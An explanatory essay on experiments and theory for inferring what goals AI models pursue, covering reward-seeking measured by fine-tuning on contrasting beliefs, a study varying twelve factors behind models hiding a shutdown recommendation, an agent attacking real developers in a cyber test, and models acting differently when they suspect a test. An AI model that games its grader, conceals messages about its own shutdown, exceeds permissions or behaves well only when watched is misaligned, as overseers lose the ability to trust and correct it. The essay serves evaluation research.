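Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward hacking more strongly, which fits the larger increase. The invented documents never mention editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing them would not lead a model to write comprehensions to satisfy the grader, so the training probably taught something broader. But nobody knew beforehand how much reward-seeking these models had learned. The result is expected if the measure works and if learning to cheat also makes a model try to satisfy its grader, so it supports the two assumptions together without testing either separately.

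### What the grader gap leaves open

The gap doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model might value high scores in themselves, or it might want them because it expects a low score to lead to further training that would change its other goals. Either kind of model would follow the grader while the grader had power over it. The umbrella example raised the same problem, and a similar test might help. An experimenter could fine-tune further copies on documents saying that scores no longer have consequences, because the developers discard them and will never train the model again. A model that values approval itself should still follow the grader, while one that uses approval as protection should have less reason to. This test would require the model to absorb a more complicated belief than one about quotation-mark preferences.

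The fine-tuning may also change more than the belief. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after the fine-tuning than before, whichever belief it had learned. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Taking the difference between two copies removes such an effect if it is equally strong in both.

Other side effects might not cancel out. In a separate test, the three models trained to please a particular party acted on its wishes in 67% to 72% of cases. After the fine-tuning, this fell to between 37% and 46%, so the procedure had weakened the preference it was meant to measure. That weakening should normally shrink the gap, so it is a poor explanation for a large one. But if fine-tuning weakens an early checkpoint's preferences more than a late one's, it could account for part of the rise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking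 via Contrastive Belief Updates* acknowledges that the team did not compare the models before and after fine-tuning on a broad range of unrelated prompts, the obvious way to look for side effects.

A gap near zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. vigji found no effect in Olmo 3, which could mean that the model wasn't seeking reward or that the invented beliefs didn't influence its behavior.

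### Varying twelve factors at once

Changing one belief requires a good guess about which proxy the model has learned. Researchers can instead vary many features of a scenario independently and estimate the effect of each. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues did this in *Propensity Inference* (2026) for what they call unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that people would disapprove of. In one of their 11 environments, a model sorts messages for a chief executive, and the unsanctioned action is to hide a message that recommends shutting down the AI.

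The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, chose 12 factors. Six are strategic, in that they affect whether the action would serve a goal the model might have. They include a conflict between the model's goal and people's, a threat to replace the model, human review of its actions, and whether the action would work. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or to avoid misaligned behaviour. Because a computer draws the value of each factor at random, no two factors are systematically confounded. The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted

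P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors, the functions c₁ to c₁₂ give their effects, and b sets the starting rate for a particular model and environment. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 50% to 67%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, a conflict between its goal and people's, and instructions about misaligned behaviour or independence. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Whether the action would work made little difference, although it should matter a great deal to a model that acts to bring about an outcome. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. They add that their cues about whether the action would work were often subtle,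 whereas some environments discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs. The models may therefore not have detected that the action was futile.

The formula also assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors, which may hide strategic behaviour. A scheming model would change its behaviour under human review mainly when it had something to conceal, so the average effect of review over all combinations could be small even if its effect during a conflict was large. Because the researchers varied the factors independently, the same data could be used to look for such interactions.

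Most models rarely misbehave, so experimenters tend to rewrite a scenario until one does, which can bias the results. Suppose someone tries 20 wordings of a scenario in which the model faces a threat, runs each 20 times, and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. If the true rate is 5% for every wording, there is about a 79% chance that the chosen wording shows a rate of 15% or more. When the experimenter then removes the threat and runs the scenario again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by judging their revisions on random combinations of factors, with and without threats, and on randomly chosen models.

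A large effect that looks like strategic disobedience can have an innocent explanation. In an environment where the user asks for an urgent email about a purchase, the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict of goals, but failed to more often when there was one. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first. The researchers point out that a tense situation may be a good reason to ask.

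### Telling the model that its target is real

A model may behave badly in a test because it thinks no real people are affected. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that one agent judged a public website to be genuine but apparently concluded that the developers it dealt with there were part of the exercise.

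An experimenter could test whether that mistake contributed to the behaviour by repeating the scenario without giving the model internet access, and telling it in half of the runs that its target is a real person outside the test. If the model attacks less often in those runs, the mistake probably contributed.

If the rate stays the same, the mistake may still have contributed, because the model may not believe the claim in the prompt. Models have reason to doubt such claims, which can be false whether they describe a situation as real or as simulated. In four other incidents, which Anthropic disclosed, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The experimenter could check whether the model believes the claim by asking it, in separate runs, how likely the target is to be real. The most informative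 runs would be those in which the model attacks even though it has written in its reasoning that the target is real.

### When a model suspects a test

A language model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, for example more carefully because it thinks someone is watching. A CoinRun agent doesn't know that someone moved the coin to study it, but a language model may know from its training data that researchers invent conflicts between graders and users for experiments.

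*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives two examples from prompts that explicitly stated a conflict. In one, the model decided to follow the users because it expected graders to reward that. In the other, it treated the grader described in the prompt as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The first response came from reasoning about reward, and the second may have too, even though both look like evidence of the intended goal. The experimenter had separated the users' wishes from those of the grader in the prompt, but the model was thinking about a different grader, the one who would score the test.

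The team also found that o3 reasoned about outside feedback and oversight more often late in its training than early on. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, the Claude 4.5 models most often said that they might be in a test. A model can say this without being sure of it or behaving differently as a result. How often the model has the same thought in ordinary use also matters. If it has the thought in 95% of tests and 90% of ordinary tasks, the thought hardly distinguishes the two, and the model's behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real work. If the figure for ordinary tasks is only 1%, a rule such as "be careful when this looks like a test" would apply in nearly all tests and hardly ever in real work.

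A low rate in tests would not necessarily be reassuring either, because models can be aware of grading without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

Suspicion can also interfere with the comparison between two versions of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how their 12 factors affected whether the Claude 4.5 models said they might be in a test. A conflict between the model's goal and people's raised the odds by a factor of up to about two. Introducing a conflict therefore changes both what the model has to gain by misbehaving and how likely it is to think it is being tested. If misbehaviour doesn't increase, the conflict may have had no effect, or the model's greater caution may have cancelled the effect out.

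Comparing only the runs in which the model voices no suspicion doesn't solve this. The runs that remain with a conflict may differ from those that remain without one, because the conflict itself influenced which runs dropped out. A better approach would be to vary the belief about testing separately, by fine-tuning copies of the model on documents that imply that scenarios of this kind come from real use or from tests:

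| | Copy that believes the scenario is real | Copy that believes it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of goals | Rate A | Rate B |
| Conflict of goals | Rate C | Rate D |

C − A is then the effect of a conflict when the model thinks the situation is real, which is the effect that matters most in practice. If D − B is much smaller, ordinary tests underestimate the danger.

This design works only if the model doesn't notice that someone has implanted the belief. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 of their samples for signs that a model suspected the invented facts were a trick. They used language models to flag suspicious passages, then read those passages themselves. They found one case, in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. This search can find only doubts that a model puts into words, and the researchers are uncertain whether the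 method will keep working on more capable models.

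## What a test result can prove in theory

Every test so far has relied on an informal idea of what it means to pursue a goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed a definition that suits experiments. Roughly, a system pursues X if it would act differently were its actions to affect X differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so blocking the pipe is not its goal. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. (*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and leaves aside whether it experiences anything.)

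In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.30. Now the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will choose left in order to end up on the right.

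The same method can show whether the mouse wants something for its own sake or only as a means. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it lands, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The tests with surplus keys and useless shields apply a similar idea less strictly.

### What moving an object leaves untested

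Moving the coin in CoinRun means that running to the end no longer leads to the coin, but it also changes how the screen looks. An agent that fetches the moved coin may therefore be tracking what its actions achieve, or it may approach anything that looks like a coin.

An experimenter could test the definition more directly by leaving the coin in place and reversing the controls. But a trained network would usually fail this test whatever its goal, because its weights no longer change and nothing on the screen reveals the reversal. Kenton and colleagues require that the agent be aware of the change, for example because it has learned about it over many trials. They accept that most trained policies don't count as agents by their definition. A thermostat doesn't either, because it would keep turning on a heater that had started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently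 if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of CoinRun's training levels, the resulting agents were much more likely to fetch it. Training as a whole therefore adapts to where the coins are, so by this definition it oddly counts as pursuing them, even in runs where the finished agent ignores them.

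Once training ends, a network can adapt only to changes it can observe. One could train a mouse on grey floors, where its steps work normally, and on icy white floors, where it slips the wrong way three times out of four. The mouse can see the cheese, which may be on either side on grey floors but is always on the right on white floors, so it learns to choose left on white. The test is a white floor with the cheese on the left. A mouse that takes account of both the ice and the cheese will choose right. A mouse that has learned "left on white" will choose left, and so will one that just steps towards any cheese it sees. Failure would be hard to interpret, though, because the mouse might only lack practice at combining what it knows about the ice with where it sees the cheese.

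### Agents and devices

In their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues use a different idea, which they took from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). One can describe a system as a device, by listing what it does in response to each input, or as an agent, by naming a goal and working out what would achieve it. The better description is the one that makes the observed path τ more probable:

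p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is the prior, the weight that each goal or device has before anyone observes the system. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment while p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. In the same framework, the probability of each goal R is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

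Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. They generated the paths with rules they wrote to imitate four kinds of policy, rather than with trained networks. A lower number in the middle columns means a better fit.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the usual place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
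| Start moved, agent wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the wandering agent, the difference between the two fits is 3, so the probability should be 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.05. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of 2.63, which rounding in the table can explain. Both values lead the method to classify the failure as one of capability.

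For the system that goes to the usual place, the odds that it is some kind of agent are e^15.9, or about 8 million to one. The list of possible goals contained every accessible square and the moving target, all with equal weight. Adding 100 times as many goals, none of which fitted the path, would still leave odds of about 80,000 to one, so irrelevant additions to the list would not overturn the conclusion.

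Concluding which goal the agent has is much less safe than ruling one out. Suppose a mouse's path has a probability of 0.2 under the goal "go to the top-right corner" and 0.001 under "get the cheese". If these are the only goals considered and they start with equal weight, the corner goal has a 99.5% probability given the path. If a third goal, "go as far up and right as possible", has the same starting weight and also gives the path a probability of 0.2, the corner goal drops to just under 50%. If the third goal starts with nine times the weight of the corner goal, the corner goal drops to about 10%. The cheese goal stays below 1% in all three cases.

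Leaving out a relevant goal can even change whether the system looks like an agent. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, an object moves towards a magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a green one. If an agent must keep one goal for the whole path, the agent description scores 92.1 and the device description 64.5 (lower is better), so with equal priors the odds are about a trillion to one that the object is a device. If agents may occasionally switch goals, the agent description's score for the same path improves to 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one that the object is an agent. A mouse that heads for cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others could also look like a device if the test allows it only one goal.

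Orseau and colleagues also classify an object that follows walls as a device. But their list had only four goals, one for each balloon, so the test could not have identified "stay by the wall" as the object's goal. Some systems are borderline whatever goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat in this group, because "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The CoinRun agent may belong there too, since "press right, and jump if something is in the way" is hardly more complicated than "get as far right as possible". At the other extreme, AlphaGo's policy network, which can play go well without looking ahead, takes only a few words to describe as an agent but a huge list of weights to describe as a device.

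Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments. Kenton and colleagues object that the approach considers only what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe might pass for an agent. They add that it can't work where there are few possible behaviours. If a system only ever chooses between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already too short for naming a goal to shorten it.

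### Ambiguity that more tests can remove

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much of an agent's reward function an experimenter could learn by running unlimited tests.

Some ambiguity would always remain, such as whether each coin is worth 1 or 2. Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference either, so no test can separate a reward function R from αR + c, where α is any positive number and c any constant. (The constant is harmless in their setting, where the agent's life never ends. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode, so an extra reward of 1 per step would make it worth avoiding a coin worth 10 for as long as possible.)

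No test can strictly rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything, because all behaviour is equally good to such an agent. This matters little in practice, since an indifferent agent that picked one of four directions at random at each step would follow any particular ten-step path only about once in a million attempts.

More tests can remove the other kind of ambiguity. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a place x. It may value only x, or it may also value another place, y, a little and pass through y whenever doing so adds no steps. A second maze shows that the agent does value y. In a third, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. If it can have only one of the two and its discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

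They prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can find the whole reward function, apart from α and c, in few tests. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of places, halving the number of candidates for the best place each round, and finds the worst place the same way. For every other place, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there and accepting a gamble between the best and worst places, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The experimenter can test all these places at once, so about 20 environments are enough for 100 places and a precision of 0.01.

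The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must have one fixed reward function that depends only on where it is, and it must behave optimally in every environment. The experimenter must know all the possible places and how each environment works, see what the agent would do everywhere in it, and be able to build any environment, including one where an action has a random outcome. Arghal and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. They often fail for maze agents too, because these agents can get stuck in levels unlike those they trained on.

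Even listing the places requires an assumption about which differences between images don't matter. A list with only "yellow gem" and "red line" leaves out the colour channels that some maze agents seemed to use. If the experimenter treats every possible image as a separate place, the list leaves nothing out, but the agent's choices about one image imply nothing about any other. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) aims mainly to generalize to new tasks, whereas most earlier work tried to imitate an agent in the environments where it had already been observed.

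### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its actions, because those also depend on the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what can be inferred from past behaviour when nobody can inspect the agent's model of the world. In the basic case, the agent maximizes a known goal and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

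Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, two patients in five have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients and treatment B works for all of them. The AI then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. It can predict how the two in five who would have had healthy blood pressure anyway will respond. Its training didn't show how the other three in five respond to either treatment once a drug has changed their blood pressure, so it could believe anything about their responses.

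Write s for the share of training cases that already match the new situation, and c for a treatment's success rate among them. The AI's expected success rate then lies between

s × c and s × c + (1 − s)

The range is 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment A and 0.4 to 1 for treatment B. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will prefer, even though B did better in every comparable case. If 90% of the patients in training had had healthy blood pressure, the ranges would be 0.45 to 0.55 for A and 0.9 to 1 for B, and the observer could rule out A. With these success rates, the ranges separate once more than two thirds of the patients in training have healthy blood pressure.

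If the coin was at the end of every training level, s is 0 for a coin anywhere else, so every action has a range from 0 to 1. For example, an agent that wants coins could believe that only coins beside a wall count. The mouse's cheese channels presented the same difficulty, since a false belief and a different desire could produce the same behaviour. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that its earlier behaviour rules out nothing.

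They also calculate what happens when the observer knows less. The table gives the lowest possible lead of one treatment over the other, as the AI might see it. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's lowest possible lead is above zero.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest lead of B over A | Lowest lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, accurate beliefs | −0.40 | −0.80 |
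| Known goal, beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Proxy goal that counts at least 90% of real successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the known one | −1 | −1 |

A lead of −1 is the lowest possible, so the behaviour in the last row gives no information. An experimenter running a decoupling test starts close to that row, because they don't know which goal the agent learned. Listing a few rival goals makes the test informative, but the list is an assumption, not a result of the experiment. The 90% figure is also an assumption, and it has to hold among patients with healthy blood pressure, so training must have included some cases like the new ones.

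### What an ambiguous training environment allows

Friedl and colleagues prove that training can return an agent with the wrong goal. They consider an agent that pursues the wrong goal as well as possible everywhere. In an ambiguous training environment, this agent also does as well as possible by the intended goal. A training method that may return any fully capable agent may therefore return this one.

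Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either of them. The theorem therefore depends partly on what the developers don't know. Someone who understood the inductive biases of networks well enough might be able to exclude the bad agent without changing the training levels.

The argument also applies to testing. If developers discard every agent that fails a decoupling test and train another, the test levels work like additional training levels. An agent whose wrong goal matches the intended one on both the training and test levels will pass.

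Sometimes a test is hard to build. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The AI may have learned to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These two goals lead to different answers only on code with bugs the engineer would miss, so the engineer can't grade a test that tells them apart. An experimenter could plant subtle bugs, so that the right answers are known in advance, and confirm that engineers who haven't been told about the bugs miss them. The test would then show which goal the AI follows on planted bugs, but not necessarily on kinds of bug that nobody knows how to plant.

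### How far one result shifts the odds

For any two goals on the list, Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | goal 1) / P(result | goal 2)

Suppose that, in levels where the coin is never directly in the way, a competent agent that wants the coin would run past it 5% of the time, while an agent that wants to go right would always run past it. After the agent runs past the coin in three such levels, the odds in favour of "go right" have risen by a factor of 20³, or 8,000.

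But there may be a 1% chance that an agent trained this way wants coins and can't recognize one that isn't beside a wall. It would then miss all of them. The probability of three misses for a coin-seeking agent becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0101

and the factor falls from 8,000 to about 99. Another thousand levels of the same kind would raise it only to 100. A check that the agent can find a misplaced coin would be worth far more than those thousand levels, which is why a result counts strongly against a goal only if the agent is competent in the test.

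"Go right" and "go to the wall" both predict that the agent will run past the coin, so seeing it do so doesn't change the odds between them. That takes a test where their predictions differ, such as the passable wall. A result that fits a goal raises its odds only against goals that predicted something else, not against unlisted goals that fit equally well. The evidence also covers only the range of situations tested. An agent that runs past coins in a hundred ordinary levels might still fetch one in a level with no right-hand end.

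### Choosing the simplest surviving goal

However many tests an agent goes through, infinitely many goals will fit its behaviour. One of them is "go right until next Tuesday, then fetch the coin". Most people would think "go right" more likely, with good reason. A prior gives each goal a weight, and the weights must add up to 1, so infinitely many goals can't all have the same weight. There are only a few short descriptions and endlessly many long ones, so nearly all the long ones must get very little. Ray Solomonoff's prior, which Orseau and colleagues discuss, gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a goal that takes 10 more bits to describe than its rival starts with about a thousandth of its rival's weight. Training may also favour simple goals, as Langosco and colleagues expect and the theory of Elliott and colleagues suggests.

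Preferring the simplest explanation can still mislead. In Amin and Singh's maze, the simplest explanation of the agent's first path was that it valued only x, but that explanation was wrong. Many methods of inferring rewards would have chosen it because they favour reward functions with few rewarded places.

Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. In English, "yellow" is simpler than "bright in the green channel", but the second feature may be easier for a maze agent's network to learn. To predict the agent's behavior, an experimenter needs to know what is simple for that network and training algorithm, and a short English description is only uncertain evidence of that.

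Orseau and colleagues point out that a Solomonoff prior soon loses influence as the observed path gets longer. But longer observation only helps distinguish between goals that predict different actions along that path. If two goals predict the same actions in every level the experimenter has tried, their relative odds stay the same however long the experimenter watches, and the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. The goal "do whatever earns reward", which the experimenter can't detect by moving objects, also has a short description, which the prior favors.

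Simplicity is safer as a guide to the next experiment. The experimenter can take the simplest surviving goal, think of its closest rivals and look for a level where they would lead to different behaviour. Amin and Singh automate part of this for an experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze. On a grid of 10 × 10 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the agent was tested in only one maze, even the best of 100 mazes left an average error of more than 5 in the inferred reward of the square that the method got most wrong. Their algorithm instead chooses mazes one at a time. It looks for the maze whose least informative result would eliminate the most candidate reward functions, runs the agent there and repeats the search with the remaining candidates.
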